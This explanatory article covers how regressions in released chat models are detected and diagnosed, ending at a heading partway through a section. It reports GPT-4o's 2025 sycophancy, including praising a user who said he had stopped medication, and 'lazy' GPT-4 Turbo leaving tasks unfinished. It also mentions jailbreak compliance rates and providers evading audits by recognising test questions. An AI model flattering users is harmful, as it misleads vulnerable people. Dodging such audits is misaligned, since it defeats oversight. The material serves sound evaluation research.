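# How faults in released language models were detected and diagnosed

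## How a chat model reaches its users and how a fault in it is noticed

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a language model, which is a program that continues text, and the software that delivers the model's answers to users. Companies keep changing both after release, and some changes make the product worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the flattery to changes in training. Four months later, Anthropic's Claude began to put Thai characters into some of its English answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to a faulty configuration that engineers had installed on some of the servers that run the model, rather than to training. Users of either product could see that the chatbot had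 got worse, but not what had caused it.

Software engineers call such an event a regression, meaning that a released model or product behaves worse after a change than it did before. The cause may lie in the model or in the software around it. The two cases needed different repairs, since OpenAI had to bring back an older model while Anthropic could keep its model and undo a setting. Following an answer through the layers that produce it shows why they also needed different evidence.

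### The layers between training and the screen

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. To choose the next token it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *P(i)* is the probability that token *i* comes next. The temperature, *T*, is a setting that concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens when it is low and spreads it out when it is high. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Before each draw, Anthropic's servers discard the least likely tokens, keeping only the most likely ones whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Since each token depends on all those before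 it, one different token early on can change the rest of the answer.

The scores come from the model's weights, billions of numbers set during training. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller collection of good answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and the developer scores them with a set of reward signals and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI wants its signals to reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules of behavior, and whether users like it. The result also depends on how much each signal counts relative to the others.

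Every stage of training can introduce a fault. Poor text or odd examples can teach the model a bad habit, and a reward signal can reinforce a habit that nobody intended. OpenAI tests many small adjustments to training separately and then merges them into a single updated model, so changes that each looked beneficial can do damage together. A fault from training is stored in the model's weights, so it is present in every product that uses the model.

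The operator of a chatbot then puts a system prompt, a set of written instructions, before each user's conversation. The model continues from that text as from any other, so one added sentence can alter every answer without any training. The harness is the product software that manages the system prompt, along with the model's other instructions, context, tools and settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is an example. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a test of such a tool always measures the harness and the model together. Some products also filter the model's answers. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) notes that a filter that blocks or rewrites answers can make a product behave very differently from the same model on its own.

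The last stage is the serving stack, the hardware and software that run the trained model and return its answers. A router sends each request to a server, a compiler translates the model's arithmetic into instructions for a particular chip, and other code selects the tokens. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. The same weights should in principle give the same probabilities on all of them, but different programs round numbers differently, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can determine which one is selected.

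In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured how much serving software alone can affect a model's benchmark scores. They ran five open-weight models on five inference engines (programs that load a model and generate text) and on a reference implementation, keeping the weights, prompts, numerical precision and hardware the same. In the worst case, a small reasoning model solved 78.5 percent of a set of school mathematics problems on the reference implementation and 61.9 percent on the Ollama engine. That case is an outlier, since the best and worst engines differed by less than six points for 17 of the 20 pairings of model and benchmark.

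The wording of answers changes far more often than the scores do. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that swapping one component inside a single engine altered the text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. A different answer is not necessarily worse. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), a study of one mid-sized open model, found that the differences were concentrated on prompts where the two most likely tokens were nearly tied. An average score can therefore look normal while the serving code fails on those prompts.

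### Detection and diagnosis

Detection is the point at which someone has good reason to believe that a regression exists. Diagnosis means finding the change or mechanism that caused it. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction in its analysis of incidents at Microsoft. It places triage, in which the company decides which team should investigate, between detection and diagnosis. It treats mitigation, which means ending the harm, as a separate task that often runs alongside diagnosis.

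Engineers may mitigate a fault before anyone knows its cause. If they are in a hurry, they may start with a rollback, which returns users to an earlier version. If the rollback works, it narrows the search to the differences between the two versions, though there may still be many.

Outsiders can sometimes detect a change without being able to identify its cause. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer models to other programs. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. They then compared the average log probabilities in adjacent windows of 24 samples and flagged a change when the difference rose far above the endpoint's usual fluctuation. In laboratory trials, the method could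 detect a single step of fine-tuning. It flagged 37 suspected changes in the monitored endpoints, but it cannot distinguish an updated model from altered infrastructure. The study reports that two providers did not answer its inquiries and two others declined to give details. A shift in probabilities also does not show that answers have become worse, so detecting a regression would require further evidence.

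Diagnosis can be difficult even with full access to the system. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. Its answers begin to deteriorate in the same two weeks that its operators re-index the documents, tighten a filter and edit the system prompt. Nothing crashes, response times stay normal, and the answers remain plausible. A broken part in ordinary software usually produces an error message, whereas AI systems, in the paper's phrase, "fail silently". Unless the operators recorded which version of each component produced each answer, they cannot quickly tell which of the three changes caused the decline.

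The Microsoft data give some idea of how often automatic monitoring misses incidents. Customers or engineers reported 38.3 percent of the incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7 percent in other cloud services. The figure for AI services should be read with caution because the data end in February 2024, nearly half of those services were still in development or preview, and most of the serious incidents were slowdowns or failed deployments; only 10.7 percent involved a decline in the quality of responses. Still, Chen and colleagues note that users were often the ones who found invalid outputs. They also found no simple match between symptom and cause, since unexpected output could come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a defect in the code or a customer's misuse of the service.

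### What each source of evidence can and cannot reveal

Users and staff who use the product can notice faults that nobody thought to test for, and they can supply the conversation in which a fault appeared, but they seldom know its cause. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and tilted toward severe problems. People also complain about quality all the time, so the first reports of a real fault look much like the usual complaints. Staff can catch problems before the public does if they use the same version. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic promised to move more of its employees to the exact public version.

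Companies also gather users' reactions in bulk through A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and habits with those of users on the old one. These tests reliably measure what people prefer but show little about why, and they offer poor protection against faults that people enjoy, such as flattery.

Behavioral evaluations score a model's outputs on chosen prompts or tasks without looking inside the model. A company can run them before release, repeat them after every change and compare the results exactly. To catch regressions, it typically keeps a set of tasks that the product already handles, on which the pass rate should stay close to 100 percent. But evaluations can reveal only faults that affect what they score, and small or rare faults can be hidden by random variation. Suppose a sound model gets 90 percent on a test of 1,000 independent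 questions, and a serving fault then ruins one answer in a hundred. The expected score drops by 0.9 points. The standard error of such a test is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 points, so the company could not distinguish the fault from chance with one run.

A test that reaches the model through a healthy server cannot detect a router that sends some customers to the wrong server, so Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

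Logs are stored records of production traffic, training outputs, code changes and system events. They are most useful for finding when and where a fault arose, such as which change went out shortly before complaints rose, which servers handled the bad requests, or in which training run an odd behavior became common. They are less useful for judging quality. Response times, for example, do not distinguish good answers from bad ones, so somebody has to read or score the text. For privacy reasons, Anthropic restricts when its engineers may see users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, and it acknowledges that this made faults harder to reproduce.

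Outsiders rarely see a developer's logs, but some programs leave records with the user. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit in which Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which are requests by the model to take actions such as reading a file or running a command.

Model internals are the weights and the activations, the numbers that a model computes while it produces an answer. Interpretability methods explain a model's behavior by examining these internals. Cesarano and Monperrus draw a contrast that shows why such methods are needed: an engineer can read a prompt or a configuration file, compare it with last week's version and work out what it does, but nobody can infer a model's behavior from inspecting its weights alone. If a fault comes from training, examining the internals might show which learned feature drives it, or whether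 two strange behaviors share one mechanism. Complaints and test scores cannot show this directly.

Examining a model's internals helps much less with faults outside the weights. A fault in a router leaves the weights unchanged. A fault in the code that selects tokens takes effect after the model has computed its scores, so the activations behind a garbled answer may be normal. Finding normal activations would help rule out a fault in the weights, but running the same weights on another server and comparing the outputs is probably an easier way to learn this. With closed models, only the developer and those it gives access can examine the internals.

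### Questions to put to each incident

Five questions make the incidents comparable: what first showed that something was wrong, which checks the model had passed before that, what located the cause, how long it took, and who is the source for the account.

Users may complain about a fault weeks before the company accepts that it exists, so the time to detection depends on whether one counts to the first complaint or to the company's acceptance. The company may then fix the fault with a rollback and settle on an explanation only afterwards. An explanation that fits the facts is weaker than one that engineers have confirmed by reproducing the fault or by removing one component at a time (ablation).

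The source for an account of a fault is usually the developer, which alone holds the logs, the code and, for closed models, the weights. Developers have a reputation to protect and decide what to publish. When a company admits that its own tests missed a fault, the admission deserves some trust because it runs against the company's interest. A reassurance deserves less trust. Anthropic, for example, states that it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand or server load, and readers outside the company have little beyond its word for that.

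Published incidents are also a skewed sample. Most of those with detailed public accounts involve faults that the checks missed and that annoyed enough people to require an explanation. When an evaluation stops a bad model before release, the company has little reason to write about it, so we cannot use the published incidents to estimate how often evaluations succeed.

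## The 2023 dispute over whether GPT-4 had got worse

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by early summer many regular users were convinced it had got worse. Some believed OpenAI had deliberately weakened the model to cut computing costs, which the company denied. Skeptics suspected that heavy users of ChatGPT were noticing more of its limitations. Both views rested largely on personal experience until July, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou published measurements in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023).

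The three researchers, from Stanford and Berkeley, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and of GPT-3.5, the older model that ChatGPT also used. OpenAI offered both versions of each model to developers as dated snapshots, so they were already known to differ, and the researchers used four tasks to measure how. On 500 questions of the form "Is 17077 prime?", GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 percent. On 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, the share of GPT-4's answers that the site accepted exactly as written fell from 52 to 10 percent.

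The other two tasks showed less sign of decline. GPT-4 directly answered 5 percent of a set of sensitive questions in June, down from 21 percent in March. When the researchers added a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, the figure fell from 78 to 31 percent. Both models gained about two points on visual puzzles. Some news outlets nevertheless concluded that ChatGPT was becoming stupider. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

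### What the tests had measured

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the first test were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 percent. They therefore gave the same models 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and left out numbers with a factor below 30 so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction.

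The March version had appeared to work out its answers. Its replies averaged 821 characters, compared with about four in June, and often listed the possible divisors one by one. But Narayanan and Kapoor found that it usually listed the right candidates and then wrote that none of them divided the number, without carrying out the divisions. They concluded that all four versions were about equally bad at the task, and that the change was in which answer each gave by default.

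The programming result had a different flaw. By June, GPT-4 had begun putting a line of three quotation marks before and after its code, probably so that a chat window would display it as a separate block. LeetCode treats those marks as part of the program, so it rejected even correct code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study had not evaluated whether the code was correct, although LeetCode had run its tests on the code with the marks included.

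A revised version of the study, published later in 2023, addressed both objections. Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to the 500 primes and rescored the programs after removing the text around the code.

| GPT-4's score, in percent | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers only (first edition) | 97.6 | 2.4 |
| Prime and composite numbers (revised edition) | 84 | 51 |
| Programs exactly as the model wrote them (both editions) | 52 | 10 |
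| Programs with the surrounding text removed (revised edition) | 52 | 70 |

A model that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, so the June score of 51 fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. The March score fits it less well, because a model that called nearly every number prime would also have scored about 50. The likely reason is that the revised test used easier composites than Narayanan and Kapoor, who had excluded those with small factors. The March version may have been able to recognize obvious composites but not test difficult ones. If so, the June version did get worse at recognizing obvious composites, though this was a much smaller decline than the first edition suggested.

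GPT-4 seems, if anything, to have improved on the programming task. Its score rose from 26 of the 50 problems (52 percent) to 35 (70 percent), but a difference of nine problems could still be chance.

### Behavior and capability

Narayanan and Kapoor's larger point was that a model's capabilities differ from its behavior. A capability is something the model can do if prompted suitably, while its behavior is what it does in response to a particular prompt. They argued that chatbots acquire their capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and which developers do not repeat for an existing model. Developers regularly fine-tune models, which is much cheaper and can bring out or suppress a capability. A lower score on a fixed prompt therefore shows a change in behavior. To show a loss of capability, a tester would also have to try other reasonable prompts and find that none restored the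 old performance.

The revised edition contains considerable evidence that GPT-4 had changed in how it followed instructions. One new task was to count the "happy" numbers in a range (a number is happy if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits leads to 1). Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 27.0 to 83.6 percent in March, but only from 32.0 to 35.2 percent in June. When the researchers asked for a yes or no inside square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5 percent of the time in March and 0.5 percent in June. In the printed example, the June version used the brackets but capitalized the word.

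Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4's results had improved on some tests. In one, they used an agent, a program that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia and answer questions in several steps. With the March version, 1.2 percent of the agent's answers matched the reference answer exactly, compared with 37.8 percent with the June version. The March version had sometimes found the right answer but put it in a form that the agent could not read.

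In a presentation that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they had found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, and that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the same abilities. Their reply undermined the evidence for a decline but did not show that there had been none. Nobody showed, for instance, that another prompt would have restored the June version's accuracy on happy numbers.

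Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the distinction also did little to help developers who had built products on GPT-4. A program that ran the model's output directly would have stopped working in June, even if the code inside the quotation marks had improved. Its operator would have experienced this as a regression, while a person reading the same answer in a chat window may have found it clearer.

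### The "lazy" GPT-4 of late 2023

A second wave of complaints followed in November and December 2023, after OpenAI introduced a new version, GPT-4 Turbo. Users reported that ChatGPT gave shorter answers, left code unfinished or explained how to do a task instead of doing it. On December 8, OpenAI (2023) replied from ChatGPT's account on X: "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional". It added that model behavior can be unpredictable and that it was looking into a fix.

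One user asked how a model could change if nobody had changed it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, OpenAI explained that differences in behavior could be subtle and might affect only some prompts. If so, the fault may have been in the November version from the start, and users took weeks to recognize it. OpenAI's statement was also about the model, so it did not rule out changes to the system prompt or the serving stack.

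Users proposed another explanation, which became known as the winter break hypothesis. ChatGPT's system prompt included the current date, so in December the model might have been imitating the people whose text it had learned from, who tend to work less that month. Rob Lynch, head of product at a legal data company, tested the idea through OpenAI's programming interface. He gave GPT-4 Turbo one coding task under two system prompts, one stating that it was May and the other that it was December, and collected 477 answers to each. Lynch's summary, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, gave an average length of 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5 percent. A t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, put the probability of a gap that large arising by chance below one in four million.

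Reports differ on whether the result could be reproduced. TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* states that others independently reproduced it but calls it inconclusive. CIO Dive reports that some users had trouble reproducing it. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (2023), the researcher Ian Arawjo argued that the lengths did not follow the bell-shaped distribution that a t-test assumes and that a more suitable test showed no difference.

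With 477 answers in each group, a t-test usually tolerates lengths whose distribution is not bell-shaped, so Arawjo's objection is not decisive by itself. A failed replication may also have used too few answers. Lynch's figures imply that answer lengths had a standard deviation of roughly 630, so a replication would have needed about 140 answers for each month to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the same effect.

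Even if the effect was real, it explains little. Lynch measured only the length of answers to a single task, and an answer can be 5 percent shorter and still complete. Users were complaining that the model declined to finish its work. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* described the hypothesis as unproven, and it remains so. Zou connected the complaints with the unintended changes in behavior that his team had measured in the summer.

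OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), dated January 25, announced a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI said that it completed tasks such as code generation more thoroughly and that the company intended it to reduce "laziness". Early in February, OpenAI's chief executive declared the problem largely solved, as Nagpaul (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'*

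OpenAI never publicly explained what had made the November version leave tasks unfinished, how the January version corrected this, or how it had measured the improvement. But it acknowledged the fault and released a model meant to repair it, so the users were probably right that something was wrong.

### How many runs it takes to see a small decline

A small drop in the success rate is much harder for users to notice than unfinished code. Suppose that one version of a model passes 60 percent of coding tasks and the next passes 57 percent, a gap about as large as the 3 percent drop that Anthropic measured in Claude Code in 2026. Someone who gives each version 20 tasks should expect an average of 12 successes from the first and 11.4 from the second, so personal experience is almost useless for detecting the drop.

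The number of runs needed follows from the standard error, which measures how far a result typically strays by chance. If each version makes *n* independent runs, with true pass rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

A tester who works at the 5 percent significance level accepts a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference between two identical versions. To keep to that level, the tester reports a difference only when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap varies around the true one, however. For it to clear the threshold 80 percent of the time (this is called 80 percent power), the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. The true gap must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors, and solving for *n* gives

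$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.60\times 0.40+0.57\times 0.43)}{0.03^2} \approx 4{,}200$$

runs for each version. Because the gap is squared in the denominator, a drop half as large would need about four times as many, or nearly 17,000. With only 50 runs per version, as in the LeetCode test, the same formula shows that a tester can reliably detect only gaps of about 27 points.

The tester can reduce the number by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. Some tasks are easy and others hard, and this adds noise if each version gets its own random selection. With identical tasks, those that both versions pass or both fail cancel out. Let *b* be the share of tasks that only the old version passes and *c* the share that only the new one passes. The drop is then *b* − *c*, and the number of tasks needed is approximately

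$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[(b+c)-(b-c)^2\right]}{(b-c)^2}$$

If the old version passes and the new one fails on 6 percent of the tasks, and the reverse happens on 3 percent, the drop is still three points, but about 780 tasks are enough. If the figures are 9 and 6 percent, the tester needs about 1,300. If the two versions' results were unrelated, they would disagree on nearly half of the tasks, and the formula would again give about 4,200. Pairing therefore reduces the number of tasks needed only to the extent that the versions pass and fail the same tasks.

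Randomness in the model limits this gain, since even an unchanged version sometimes answers the same question differently. Chen and colleagues measured this on a survey of opinion questions. Two runs of the March version of GPT-3.5 disagreed on 2.8 percent of the questions and two runs of the June version on 7.0 percent, while 27 percent of the opinions changed between March and June. Averaging several runs of each task reduces the noise but does not make up for having few tasks. Running each of 50 tasks 84 times also gives 4,200 results, but they provide precise information only about those 50 tasks.

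Comparing versions task by task can also reveal changes that barely affect the average. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4's score fell only from 86.6 to 82.4 percent between March and June, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed. The June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

### Testing from outside whether a model has changed

Outsiders who want to know only whether a company has changed a model can do without scores altogether and compare the text that it produces. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. The tester collects one set of answers from a reference, such as the published weights or the same endpoint at an earlier date, and another from the endpoint under test, using the same prompts. If the two sources are the same, answers from different sets should resemble each other as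 closely as answers within one set do. The test measures the resemblance of two answers to the same prompt, *k*, by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then estimates

$$D = E[k(y,y')] + E[k(z,z')] - 2E[k(y,z)]$$

where *y* and *y′* are two answers from the reference, *z* and *z′* are two from the endpoint, and *E* is the average over many such pairs. *D* is zero when the sources are identical. To find out whether an observed value is larger than chance would produce, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate it.

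Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent to detect quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits to save money) and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text). It was much less able to detect the mildest alteration, a switch to 16-bit numbers. The researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, spending less than a dollar on each. Eleven gave answers that were detectably different from those of Meta's published weights.

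An audit that costs a dollar is cheap to run once but expensive to run every hour. For their hourly monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues used the log-probabilities of the possible next tokens, which carry more information than the single token the software selects. They tested three methods on 290 altered versions of five small open models, some barely different from the original. They summarized each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher reading for a changed model than for an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

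| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, compared one by one | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test on 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The costs are based on the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Log-probability tracking is not clearly more accurate than the algebra questions, since the margins of error overlap, but it costs about two thousand times less. Its main limitation is access, since only 23 percent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

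*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without them. It finds prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied, then sends those prompts at the lowest possible temperature. Suppose a small change to the model raises one token's score by 0.05 relative to the other's. At a temperature of 1, that token's share of the two rises from 50 to about 51 percent, too small a change to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to more than 99 percent. The model used to return each token about half the time and now almost always returns the same one, so a few requests are enough to detect the change.

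In a similar trial with nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 with five such prompts and three answers to each. Hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The AUC was 0.87 even when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints. They also checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and identified lasting changes in eight. One of these matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

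Other methods are more expensive but have different strengths. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends 800 short requests for each check and compares the distribution of answers with an earlier one. In controlled trials it detected a new model, new serving software and quantization at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. *DiFR* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares each answer from an endpoint with about 100 from a copy of the model on the tester's own computer, so it works only for models with public weights.

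A provider can make a substitution harder to detect by sending only a random portion of requests to a cheaper model, or by recognizing test questions and answering those with the advertised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers both methods. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses the first and tries to estimate what share of requests a reseller diverts.

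The changes that these tests detect may be harmless. In one change that Chauvin and colleagues flagged, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens differed, probably because the provider had made a superficial change to how it converted tokens into text. When Leshin and colleagues asked the provider Parasail about an alert in December 2025, it confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. To learn whether customers were getting worse answers, someone would have had to score the answers, using samples as large as those calculated above. The cheap tests mainly help show when such an evaluation is worth paying for.

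*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a single model name that OpenAI can point to an updated version without notice. They found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. The review also notes that none of the studies it covers, including this one and that of Chen and colleagues, states the smallest change its method could have detected, so a finding of no change in such a study is hard to interpret.

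## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear even when it was untrue or bad for them. OpenAI published two accounts of the fault in little more than a week, although it never explained what had made GPT-4 "lazy" in late 2023. It acknowledged that the new version not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

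### Five days in April

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for The New York Times. They report that in March, a month before the update, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of psychological distress, so they may have missed plenty of evidence in the logs.

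OpenAI rolled out the update from Thursday, April 24, to Friday, April 25. The company expected users to find the change subtle, so it made no formal announcement, although Altman wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users complained at once, and over the weekend they posted screenshots on Reddit and X. In the best-known example, a user presented a plan to sell "shit on a stick". According to VentureBeat (2025), ChatGPT called the idea genius, suggested investing $30,000 and described the product as "performance art disguised as a gag gift". Willison (2025) linked to the prompt that had produced the answer, which let readers check it.

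Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a more worrying exchange, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Some of these users were testing the chatbot, and VentureBeat describes one who pretended to have paranoid delusions. Screenshots of such tests are still good evidence of how the model behaved, because it would have received the same words from someone who meant them, but they do not show that anyone was harmed.

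By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had accepted that the model was not behaving as intended. Altman admitted on X, in a post Willison reproduced, that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

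OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on April 29. In this short post, the company blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback without considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The longer account followed on May 2 and described the training, the checks and the decision to launch.

OpenAI thus took about two days after the rollout ended to accept that it had a regression. It says it spent those days monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. It is unclear how much its own monitoring contributed, but neither account mentions an automatic alarm.

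### The checks that the update had passed

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's engineers trained many candidates for the update with slightly different recipes. The company kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then tested these on some of its users. Employees called the winner HH.

The scores came partly from what OpenAI calls offline evaluations, which test a model's behavior on fixed sets of prompts. They covered mathematics, programming, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results "generally looked good". None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. Most of these tests had little chance of revealing the fault, because a model can flatter users and still solve equations correctly.

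OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm that malicious users might do with the model's help, whereas the April update put ordinary users at risk by encouraging them too much. The company also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide and health, and had some tests for hallucination and deception, which it used mainly to track overall progress. It reserved red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for its most advanced models and risky new products. OpenAI does not say whether this update was red-teamed.

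Experienced staff also talked with each candidate at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and that some felt the behavior was "slightly off". Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a stronger account. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in extravagant language. Three employees said that the team had even set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

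Both versions could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal objection. But if the employees remember correctly, OpenAI's staff had detected and named the regression before the public saw it.

In the last check, an A/B test, OpenAI looked at patterns of use, which of two answers users preferred, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The test was less informative than it seemed because OpenAI had also trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as explained below. Any flattery the model had learned from these ratings would have counted in its favor.

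Averages also hide harm to a few people. Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI says only that a small number of users took part in the trial. If 10,000 did, about seven of them would have been in this group. If all seven had switched from approving of the chatbot to disapproving, the approval rate would have fallen by 0.07 percentage points.

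OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores and a favorable A/B test against some testers' doubts. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". Willison considered it the company's biggest mistake to trust the numbers over the vibe checks. This is easier to see in hindsight, since testers may have had doubts about many updates that turned out well, and OpenAI has not published how often their doubts proved justified. Still, these doubts concerned a quality that the other checks had not measured, so the good results did not address them.

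### How a reward for user approval can favor flattery

OpenAI said it combined several changes in the update because each had looked beneficial by itself. They included better use of user feedback, improvements to memory (the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations) and fresher data.

One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI found this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since a user may give one because an answer is correct or because it is pleasant to read. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

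An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that a user asks whether to put her savings into a weak business plan. During training, the model writes a candid answer that explains the risks and a flattering one that calls the plan brilliant. The primary signal, *P*, gives the candid answer 0.80 and the flattering one 0.60. The approval signal, *U*, estimates the chance of a thumbs-up at 0.40 for the candid answer and 0.90 for the flattering one. If the approval signal has weight *w*, the total reward is

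$$R = P + wU$$

The flattering answer wins when its advantage in approval, multiplied by the weight, exceeds its disadvantage on the primary signal. This happens when 0.50*w* > 0.20, or *w* > 0.4. Suppose the developer chooses a safe weight of 0.3 and separately adds a reward for a warm tone, which gives the flattering answer another 0.08.

| Invented training recipe | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Lead of the candid answer |
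|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| With user approval | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| With a reward for warmth | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| With both | 0.92 | 0.95 | −0.03 |

The flattering answer overtakes the candid one only when both changes are made. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.20 higher in every row, so it loses influence only because the other rewards outweigh it. If many training prompts show the same reversal, the model learns a general habit of flattery.

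The candid answer's lead also shrinks with each change until it disappears. A developer might have noticed this trend by measuring flattery after each change, but measurements of general quality alone would have shown two improvements.

### What OpenAI showed and what it inferred

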